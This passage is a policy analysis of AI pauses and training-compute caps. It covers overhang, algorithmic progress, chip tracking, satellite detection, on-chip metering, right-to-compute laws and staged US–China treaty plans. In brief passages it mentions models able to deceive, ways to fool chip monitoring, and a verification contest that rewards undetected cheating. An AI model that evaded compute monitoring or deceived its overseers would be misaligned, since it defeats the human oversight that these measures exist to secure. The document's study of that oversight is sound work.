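Jones finds that concern for future generations can also justify accepting more risk from AI. If AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to later generations raises the acceptable risk above 90% in one version of his model, because refusing AI in that model means refusing it forever, so every later generation has shorter lives. A five-year delay would deny longer lives only to people who die during those five years. The result is therefore an argument against a permanent ban, or a temporary halt that officials never lift, but not against a short delay.

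### Is blocking a cure itself a harm?

The journalist Kelsey Piper wants AI companies to slow down because humanity could not recover from the worst outcomes, but she also takes seriously the lives that faster AI might save. She notes that about 150,000 people die every day and that five million children a year die before the age of five. If AI could do the work of top scientists, she argues, hundreds of millions of AI researchers could work on disease, and a cancer cure that might otherwise arrive in 2200 could come within years. Her grandparents were in their nineties when she wrote this, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer.

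A patient with a terminal illness might object that a government that caps training does something worse than failing to help her, because it stops people who want to develop treatments. Most people think that stopping a rescuer is worse than not attempting a rescue. Bostrom adds that a delay would most harm people who are old, ill or poor, because they have the least time to wait or the most to gain.

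Drug trials partly answer this objection. Regulators make drug companies wait for trial results, and some patients die in the meantime, but few people would abolish trials. A dying patient can sometimes choose to take an untested drug because she bears most of the risk, but she cannot consent to an AI catastrophe on behalf of everyone else. The objection is still a good reason to keep any limit narrow and short. A government that imposed one could also save lives in other ways, since many people die of curable diseases.

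### What the time would be for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when it was first widely proposed, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the models they had. Those models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He considers today's models an excellent source of evidence about how alignment succeeds and fails, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

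Amodei's argument about 2023 is strongest for alignment experiments. Governments could have used the time for other things, such as developing the tools they still lack for verifying agreements. But a pause then would also have postponed the models that he now finds useful to study.

Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that might last for decades, disagree with Amodei mainly about how quickly a delay would reduce risk. If research on current models removes much of the danger in a year or two, later years of delay have the same drawbacks but reduce risk less. If alignment needs fundamental discoveries, a two-year delay could achieve almost nothing, and only a long halt would be worth the drawbacks.

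MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares would use a long halt to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biology, because scientists would have to develop the technique and the enhanced people would then do the research at human speed. Running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer would be faster, but Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far off, and fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Carlsmith would rather have AI systems do much of the alignment research. That would require capable models and plenty of computing, so a halt that took these away would make the delay less useful.

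Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence by several years, but warns against demanding near-certainty before development resumes. Officials should keep comparing the benefits of another year of delay with its harms. The MIRI treaty requires expert agreement before the halt ends, which leaves little room for that comparison.

Restraint also depends on what rivals do. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to wait, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so both countries may do best by waiting. An agreement could therefore work even between purely self-interested countries, if each believes the other will keep it.

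### When a limit is lifted

A common objection to training caps is that they might make later progress more sudden. While a cap is in force, factories keep making chips. When it ends, companies could use all those chips for a much larger training run, and AI capabilities might jump. This unused potential is called an overhang.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a jump can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or fails, and companies can then catch up with where they would have been without it. They are unlikely to catch up completely, because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the company had already done one of 10^27. Companies would also have missed the income and research help that the models in between would have provided.

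The jump could still be large. If chip supply grew fivefold a year during a three-year freeze, matching the recent growth in frontier training compute, companies could train with 125 times as much computing on the day the cap ended. A cap that doubled every year would reduce that to about 16 times, and would give people experience with models of intermediate ability. But the gap between the cap and the chip supply would keep growing, so a sudden repeal would become more dangerous each year. The safest way to end a cap would be to raise it faster than the chip supply grows. After a three-year freeze, a cap that rose tenfold a year would take about seven years to catch up with a supply still growing fivefold a year.

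Limits on chip production largely avoid this problem, because the extra chips would not exist and manufacturers would need time to build factories and chips after the limits ended. AI Impacts makes a similar point about policies that raise the price of computing.

Better methods can also accumulate, depending on the kind of limit. Under a cap measured in FLOP, companies could use most new methods immediately in smaller runs, so capabilities would rise gradually. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a perplexity limit, unused methods could build up until the limit ended. A ban on research would prevent this only if officials could enforce the ban.

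Chips used to serve customers could make a jump more serious, because they could run many copies of a new model at once. A reader of the AI Impacts post estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but that one copy could run on about eight.

In the simple model, an overhang raises p1, the risk that remains after the delay. Suppose a five-year delay would have cut the risk from 10% to 5%, but a rushed catch-up raises it back up to 7%. The delay would still save 240 million lives on average, more than the 150 million lost by waiting. If the catch-up raised the risk to 9%, the delay would not be worthwhile. An overhang is therefore a good reason to plan how a cap will end, but it does not show that every cap is harmful.

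### How much research slows when computing is cut

The length of a delay also depends on how much the limit slows research into better methods. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily extra labour can replace computing, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, meaning labour replaces computing fairly easily. A second model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave an elasticity near zero, meaning labour can hardly replace computing at all.

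The table shows what these estimates would imply if a company had a quarter of its former research computing. It assumes that labour and computing are equally important at first, that the number of human researchers stays the same, and that halving both labour and computing halves the pace of research.

| How easily labour replaces computing | Pace with human researchers | Pace with automated researchers |
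|---|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity 2.6) | 58% | 25% |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 50% | 25% |
| Hardly at all (elasticity 0) | 25% | 25% |

Automated research slows to a quarter of its former pace in every row because the cut reduces both the number of AIs doing research and the computing for their experiments. Real companies use people and AI together, so they would fall between the two columns. The slowdown would be milder if research has diminishing returns. For example, if doubling both labour and computing raised the pace by only about 40%, automated research would slow to half its former pace. The data cover only a few companies and end before AI did much of their research.

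These figures apply to limits on research computing, such as an allocation limit. A training cap alone might instead speed up research into better methods, because companies could move chips from large training runs to experiments and automated researchers.

The pace of research affects how long a delay can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that ignored a pause and had a tenth of the leader's computing could catch up in a little over two years. Catching up would take almost four and a half years if less computing halved the pace of research, or just over one year if automated researchers doubled it.

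## How a cap spreads to smaller machines and what powers it needs

A training cap set at a fixed number of FLOP becomes less effective as training methods improve. Officials could keep it effective only by lowering it, and each reduction would bring more machines and people under the rule.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two effects of this progress. Developers could eventually train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without exceeding the cap, or on a cluster too small to need monitoring. Officials would therefore have to lower both the cap on training and the limit on unmonitored hardware.

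### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Barnett, who works at MIRI, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates differ so much mainly because researchers measure different things over different periods.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues used models released between 2012 and 2023 to measure how much less computing newer models needed to predict text as well as older ones. Their figure therefore reflects better pretraining and leaves out most of what models now gain in post-training. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft treaty. He estimated how much less computing recent models needed to match earlier models' scores on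 tests of practical skills. Those scores also improve with better data, reinforcement learning and training on the outputs of stronger models. IFP's estimate of tenfold or more is between the two.

The highest estimate might not hold under a worldwide cap, because a small developer can copy skills from a stronger model only if somebody has trained one. A sixtyfold rate also seems unlikely to last, because it would mean that after five years one H100 could do in about a second what takes 10^24 FLOP today.

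Even the threefold rate may overstate progress on small machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and others, 2025) found that most of the past gain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, a change that helped large models much more than small ones. If future advances follow the same pattern, small clusters will catch up more slowly than the average rate suggests.

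### The arithmetic at threefold a year

If a capability takes C FLOP today, it takes C ÷ 3^t FLOP after t years of threefold annual progress. The table starts from 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft. It uses the earlier rate of 10^15 useful FLOP per second for each H100 and an assumed tenth of that for a gaming computer.

| Years from now | Computing needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one gaming computer |
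|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 320 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 110 years |
| 3 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 weeks | 12 years |
| 5 | 4 × 10^21 | 3 days | 16 months |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 18 minutes | 2 days |

The last column is optimistic, because a gaming computer has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. But chips are also getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. If so, a job that needs $500,000 of chips today would need about $400 of chips in five years.

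Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model takes, so the table does not show when small machines become dangerous. If the danger starts at models that need 10^26 FLOP today, everything in the table happens about four years later, or just over six years later if it starts at 10^27. This uncertainty matters about as much as the uncertainty over the rate of progress.

### When a cap reaches ordinary computers

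Under the MIRI draft, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach the cap. Suppose officials wanted to keep that two-year margin for everything that takes 10^24 FLOP today, and the computing required fell threefold each year. They would have to lower the hardware limit to five H100s after one year and to less than one H100 after two and a half. After about four and a half years, the limit would cover gaming computers.

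The cap would fall to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years. Without exemptions, it would then ban new models like AlphaFold 3. After just over six years, it would ban all ten specialised scientific models compared earlier, including some that university laboratories trained on a few chips.

If a cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and officials lower it threefold a year, a rule aimed at frontier training therefore begins to restrict ordinary computing after about two to five years. Officials might not need to lower it so soon, because Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly to leave a margin for better methods. A cap that started at 10^27 and fell at the same rate would take more than ten years to reach 10^22.

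Small machines could also come under control much more suddenly. Barnett notes that a trained model needs only a few chips to run, and the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to watch every cluster able to run it. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove to a rival country that no copies remained.

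Scher and colleagues recognise that a falling threshold would eventually reach consumer computers, which would become dangerous if methods kept improving. They write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor these computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

### Which data centres officials could find

Enforcement becomes difficult well before the threshold reaches home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect lower thresholds to make monitoring and tracking more expensive though still possible, since inspectors can switch off a monitored site if they are unsure what it is doing, and only a few companies make advanced chips. But finding undeclared chips becomes impractical as sites get smaller.

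Satellites can reliably pick out data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that level and missed all four below it.

| H100s at the site | Power use | Data centres this size or larger, worldwide | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
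|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Usually | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1,325 to 30,000 | Doubtful | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | No | 4 months |

The counts are rough and probably miss many company-owned and Chinese sites. Even so, the table shows that satellites alone could not enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP today, because a site at the edge of what they can detect would reach the cap in just over a day. They are much better suited to a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which the same site would need about three years to reach.

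Officials would also use sales records, building permits, electricity data and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public data to show how many chips open sources can trace. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15% to the buildings that house them and 78%, or 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. The rest were about 1.1 million chips attributed to China and 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

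The 15% figure understates what governments could achieve, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no power to demand answers. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public knows about. But the number of missing chips matters more than their share. If 10,000 of the million unaccounted-for chips, or 1%, were in one place and performed like H100s, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in just over a day. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one with 100,000 would be hard to hide.

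This search would matter most at the start of an agreement. If governments then tracked every new chip, the undeclared stock could not grow, and its chips would gradually fail or become outdated. Better methods would still make each remaining chip more useful for breaking the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary graphics cards out of their analysis, so it does not cover when home computers would matter.

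### Slowing progress by restricting research

The MIRI draft restricts research so that the threshold does not have to keep falling. If the restrictions slowed the yearly fall in the computing a capability needs from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a hundredfold fall would take about 11 years instead of four.

Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. But the treaty's proposal to track and interview researchers would fail if those researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if governments ran secret programmes that inspectors could not enter. Rules written for human researchers would also be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

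The harm to open science would be serious. Computer scientists usually publish their methods and code so that others can check and improve them. If officials classified a training method as dangerous, reviewers could not test it and teachers could not explain it to students. Universities would lose the most, because they have few chips and so depend on efficient methods. More efficient training also saves electricity, so restricting it would hinder one way to reduce the load data centres place on the grid.

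American courts might strike down restrictions on publishing. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from freely publishing encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The case therefore left no binding precedent, but it shows how a researcher might challenge a ban on publishing AI methods.

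Gundlach and colleagues believe that capabilities will spread to people with small budgets in any case, because extra computing brings diminishing returns. In their model, they assume that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of a fixed amount of computing by 2.8 each year, on top of the 1.4-fold gain from cheaper chips. They expect people who only want to run models to catch up even faster. By the slowest estimate they found, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls by a factor of nine each year.

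The evidence that cheaper and smaller models are catching up with the best ones is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in test scores between the best commercial models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed considerably. They found no clear convergence for models of a fixed size, and that comparison is a better guide to what a developer with little computing can train. They call those data inconclusive and say the gap may even be growing.

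Research restrictions could slow the spread of capabilities. If governments stopped all algorithmic progress, only cheaper chips would help small developers, and a hundredfold gain would take about 14 years instead of a little over three. No government could stop it completely, but this difference is why Scher and colleagues consider research restrictions essential.

### Who would control the computing

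Enforcing a low threshold would require a register of chips, inspectors with access to private buildings, official approval for software, and interviews with scientists. Barnett suggests that internet providers might also have to watch for suspicious data traffic if developers learned to train large models across many small sites. A government with all these powers could use them against its opponents.

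The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that this danger could be as serious as the one a cap is meant to prevent. Whoever ran a strict worldwide regime would have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and computing is so important. Politicians could use that power to make their rule permanent, especially while many democracies are weakening. The essay adds that permanent tyranny might be worse than extinction if it involved enough suffering. People who weigh a large risk of catastrophe against a delay they assume is harmless therefore leave out a risk that the delay creates.

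Supporters of controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have monitored for decades without becoming tyrannies. The essay rejects this comparison. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can prevent bombs without knowing how anyone uses the electricity. AI chips have thousands of legitimate uses, so inspectors would have to look at what users were doing with them. The essay's author, who helped advise the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded there probably isn't one. The author still supports some export controls and identity checks on customers.

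Scher and colleagues think the present course is more likely than their treaty to lead to authoritarian rule. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps in partnership with a government. If the company also made it obedient, one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give countries time to create institutions to prevent this. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

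Their reply is strongest if superintelligence is close and only a few people would control it. If it is decades away, or if ordinary laws could keep its owners accountable, the treaty would create dangerous powers to prevent something unlikely. The proposed safeguards are also weaker within a country than between countries. China could veto an American proposal in the treaty's council, but neither country could protect the other's scientists from their own government.

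The danger also depends on the threshold. A rule for sites above 10 megawatts would cover perhaps a thousand data centres, nearly all owned by companies or governments. A threshold of 100 H100s could cover tens of thousands of sites, including universities and hospitals. A rule that covered gaming computers would affect hundreds of millions of people at home. The argument about authoritarian rule is therefore fairly weak against a high cap that covers only the largest companies, but very strong against a cap that officials keep lowering as methods improve.

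### Monitoring built into chips

Chips that monitored themselves might make enforcement less intrusive. A chip could count its own operations, sign the total with a secret key installed at the factory, and send only that figure to a regulator. The regulator would learn how much computing a company had used without seeing its code, data or customers.

Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter:

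- Engineers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. This would be the cheapest option, but the counters were made for finding faults and are not secure against a dishonest owner.
- A separate processor in a sealed case could check everything that enters or leaves the chip. Breaking the seal would erase its keys. Nobody yet knows how much this would slow the chip.
- Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip could each hold an allowance of computing that runs down with use. The chip would stop working if the owner did not get a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

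None of these is ready to enforce a treaty. Ansari found no working prototypes of secure meters and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them. Replacing enough old chips with new ones would take another four years. If work began now, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, if the computing needed for training fell threefold a year, a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take between about 10^20 and 2 × 10^21, so machines much smaller than the metered data centres could already do it.

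Simpler tools could be available sooner. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long, and physical inspections need no new technology. Servers at known locations could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it coded messages and timing its replies, since no signal can travel faster than light. Setting up and running this location system might cost less than $1 million over several years.

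Even a secure count of operations would not show whether chips were training a model, or which chips were training the same one. Officials would need to know both to apply a training cap. Some newer chips can run a program in a protected area and confirm facts about it without revealing it. Ansari reports that on the H100 this works for only one chip at a time, while frontier training uses thousands of chips.

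Monitoring hardware could also increase the power that critics fear. If chips need a regularly renewed licence to run, whoever issues the licences can shut down the data centres of a company, a university or a country. Some designs would require a majority of governments to approve a licence. That would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but countries in the minority would have to trust the rest with their computing. A meter that reports only totals is less dangerous and would suit a high threshold for large data centres. It would do little to make a very low threshold acceptable, because officials would still need to know what people were doing on small machines.

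### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have responded to the prospect of such controls by trying to protect computing by law. Montana was first, with its legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

The law treats owning and using computers as part of the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution. If the state or a local government restricts the lawful private use of "computational resources", the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition of computational resources covers almost everything involved in computing, including hardware, software, algorithms and networks. A compelling interest is one of the highest importance that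 the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The law gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with deception and fraud;
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly spread deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content; and
- preventing or reducing nuisances caused by data centres.

The law's examples of compelling interests don't include catastrophic risk from AI, but the list is open, and the preamble mentions concerns that powerful computing could threaten public health and safety. A Montana court might therefore accept preventing a catastrophe as a compelling interest. The harder question would be whether a rule was narrow enough. A requirement to test the largest models would probably have a better chance than a ban on all large training runs, and a limit on home computers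 would have very little chance.

The law also requires anyone who uses an AI system to make important decisions in controlling critical infrastructure to adopt a reasonable risk management policy. Before passing the bill, the legislature removed a requirement for a way to shut the system down and return control to people, although the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says the law includes it.

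Supporters of a right to compute want governments to justify restrictions before imposing them, instead of making developers ask for permission. State Policy Network's *Right to compute explained* objects to compute thresholds even when they cover only the largest developers, arguing that they make it easier to regulate smaller amounts of computing later. This objection has some force against a falling cap, which restricts smaller amounts of computing as it drops, but a threshold that triggers testing does not have to fall in the same way.

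The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has published ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* as a model. It is essentially identical to Montana's law, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. Few states have followed so far:

| State | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
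| Montana | Right to Compute Act | In force since April 2025 |
| Arizona | HB 2342, on computing at home | Signed into law in 2025 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Passed the House in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Failed by April 2026 |
| Ohio | HB 392 | A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026 |
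| South Carolina | H 4657 | Introduced in January 2026, not advancing in late April |
| Virginia | HB 1521 | Introduced, not advancing in late April 2026 |

The New Hampshire bill had strong support at first, with a House committee backing it 15 to 0, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) is the source for the reports on South Carolina, Virginia and the failed amendment. LSSC, which opposes state interference in local government, objects that most of these bills would make it very hard for towns to restrict AI.

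Arizona's law, *HB 2342*, is much narrower than Montana's. It stops cities, towns and counties from regulating the lawful use of computing power in a home. It would keep a city council from restricting someone who trains a model on a gaming computer there, but it would not limit the state.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would apply to state agencies and local governments but not to the legislature, which could still pass any restriction it wanted. Its exceptions resemble Montana's and add rules on how public employees use AI. A committee approved the bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* lists no vote by the full House. The bill will lapse unless legislators pass it before their session ends in December.

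In November, Ohio voters approved all 21 local measures to restrict or ban data centres (Donaldson, 2026, *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck*). HB 392 would stop local governments from enforcing such measures unless they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A town could rely on the exception for public nuisances such as noise, but it might struggle to show that only a complete ban would work.

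None of these laws could stop a national cap or a treaty that Congress had put into law, because federal law overrides state law. Montana's act states that it does not displace federal law. A state legislature can also repeal or override its own statute, so lasting protection from state lawmakers would require a constitutional amendment like the one that failed in New Hampshire.

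## Choosing between near-term steps and a sweeping regime

Supporters of right-to-compute laws want strict limits on computing to be hard to adopt, while many AI safety researchers want governments to make them easier to adopt, even if nobody needs them yet. The choice is difficult because governments have to make it before they know how dangerous AI will become.

### Three positions

The Trump administration acts as though modest steps are enough for now. It tests models under voluntary agreements and relies on an accord in which companies police themselves. Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A reasonable argument for modest steps is that early rules may target the wrong danger, which is why Anthropic supported only transparency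 laws until June 2026.

Others want modest steps that also prepare for stronger limits. IFP and the AI Futures Project take this view, as did the AI company employees who signed the July open letter. Barnett argues for preparation in *The Closing Window*, although he also helped write MIRI's draft treaty.

Scher and colleagues want strong limits as soon as governments will accept them. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and warn that a treaty will become harder to enforce the longer governments wait. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

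Amodei falls between the last two groups. He wants a law that limits the speed of automated AI research now, but thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

| Position | Cost if the danger proves small | What it fails to prevent if the danger proves large |
|---|---|---|
| Modest steps are enough for now | Staff time for tests and reports, and some delayed releases | A company could train a dangerous model before officials had the power or tools to stop it |
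| Modest steps should prepare for stronger limits | Public money, lost chip sales and less privacy for chip owners | The danger could arrive before the preparations were ready, or officials could hesitate to use them |
| Strong limits are needed at once | Years without some new medicines and other benefits, and intrusive powers that governments might misuse | A secret project could continue, or a new method could need too little computing for inspectors to notice |

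If the danger proves small, preparation costs far less than a halt. But preparation protects people only if officials recognise the danger in time and act. Strong limits now therefore make the most sense if a dangerous model would appear with little warning.

### Changes that governments could not undo

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. He lists 15 developments that would make this harder and sorts them by how easily governments could reverse them.

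| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new approaches to AI, including getting more from a model by running it for longer; creating a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can run and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; shifts in world power or a war between the United States and China |
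| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; countries' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Some of these problems make others worse. For example, a war between the United States and China would probably end any talks on inspections and give both countries a stronger reason to build more advanced AI.

Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes a model that could greatly help someone build a dangerous successor, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. A model that automated most AI research might therefore qualify.

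Governments might not notice when it became too late to act. Nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they have clear evidence. He recommends five kinds of measure, which he expects to cost relatively little:

1. Governments would find existing chips, require new ones to confirm their location in order to work, and steer small buyers towards cloud services.
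2. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would keep advanced production in a few places.
3. Public funding would support tools that distinguish training from inference and can withstand tampering by a state.
4. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and chip stockpiles, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.
5. The United States and China would begin sharing information, such as the locations of large data centres.

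Cheap preparation can be worthwhile even if governments will probably never need it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they will one day want strong limits, that preparation makes those limits five percentage points more likely to work, and that working limits would cut the chance of human extinction by two percentage points. Preparation then saves 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 8 billion lives, or 800,000 on average, which is worth $80 billion even at $100,000 a life. All three percentages are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the harm that governments could do by misusing their new powers.

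Barnett's measures do the least to prevent the changes he considers most permanent. Three of the five mainly concern chips, and none would stop researchers from finding more efficient methods or companies from training a dangerous model. With reports on capabilities, governments might learn of a danger in time to intervene, but they would still need the power to do so. If a dangerous model is only a year or two away, his analysis supports stronger limits than he recommends.

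The measures would also make a complete halt easier. Barnett writes that governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI as to halt it. People who oppose a halt therefore have a reason to oppose the measures too. The first measure would also make chip owners depend on whoever ran the location checks, and a university that wanted its own small cluster might have to rent computing instead.

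### IFP's conditional plan

In its August 2026 report, IFP proposes deciding in advance what would justify a slowdown. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set a risk threshold for them. If research crossed the threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing to other work, such as serving more customers, developing specialised systems like AlphaFold, or making AI and society safer. IFP does not think today's research justifies such a shift, and it expects that AI could still advance much faster under the plan than it does now.

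A national ban on data centres does badly on IFP's five criteria for near-term measures (described earlier) because it restricts harmless computing, slows the spread of existing AI and costs a great deal even if the danger never appears. A larger budget for government testing does well on all five, as long as officials cannot use the tests to favour particular companies.

The report makes 23 recommendations. Several would be useful even if AI never automated its own development:

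- **Government expertise.** Congress would give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. It would also let CAISI place staff inside AI companies.
- **Plans for a sudden advance.** CAISI would draft guidelines with risk thresholds, required levels of human oversight, and a plan for moving researchers and computing.
- **Verification.** A consortium of government and industry would develop ways to check how companies and countries use their chips. In one proposed competition, each team would run a small cluster under a mock agreement. Teams could win prizes for cheating without detection or for proving that a rival had cheated.
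- **Defences.** AI would help find and fix flaws in widely used software, and the government would spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens early.

Better defences could also reduce the need for limits. Restricting American models gives defenders only a few months to prepare before Chinese models catch up. If software and public health systems could withstand more capable AI, AI research could go further before a slowdown became necessary.

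The plan's main weakness is that nobody has set the threshold. Another is that crossing it would only prompt officials to consider moving resources. If officials took a year to agree that research had crossed the threshold and decide what to do, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about sevenfold in that time at the pace METR has measured since 2023.

The AI Futures Project suggests a more specific trigger for slowing companies sharply, the point at which they would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. In August, its members' central forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gives shorter forecasts. In August, the members disagreed about whether to slow companies sharply straight away, but all supported a moderate trial. They particularly favoured reserving 5% to 20% of computing for safety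 research, so that regulators could learn how to enforce such a rule before they needed a stricter one.

### A treaty in stages

Scher and colleagues describe how countries might reach their treaty in six stages. They present this as a hypothetical scenario and set no dates.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
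2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the treaty's limits and test ways to check how each side uses its chips.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse and the concentration of power.
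6. The world builds superintelligence with the resulting safeguards in place.

IFP's recommendations would accomplish much of what the first two stages are meant to. Both plans call for better knowledge of where rivals keep their chips, more research on verification, and talks between the United States and China. They differ at the third stage, when Scher and colleagues would negotiate a ban on large training runs whether or not a new danger had appeared, while IFP would restrict research only after that research crossed the risk threshold.

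Moving slowly through the stages would weaken the treaty. If the first three stages took three years and the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, that requirement would fall 27-fold before the cap took effect. A capability that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today would then fit within a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Negotiators would have to lower the cap or accept more capable models than it was meant to allow.

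Even a treaty that imposed strong limits at once would depend on some of Barnett's preparations. Scher and colleagues want authorities to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Finding every cluster above the 16-chip limit would take two years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach the cap, so inspectors would arrive just in time. But a cluster of 5,000, which has the same day-10 deadline, could reach the cap in a little over two days. To narrow this gap, governments would need to locate these clusters before the treaty started, as Scher and colleagues also recommend.

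### Do small steps use up political support?

People often worry that small steps reassure the public without making AI much safer, so politicians feel free to move on. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related concern about letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, and he objects to trusting Amodei with so much power.

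The September accord on superintelligence is a good example of what critics fear. On September 8, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". His announcement had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later. By the end of the month, the White House had responded with a voluntary accord that set no penalties.

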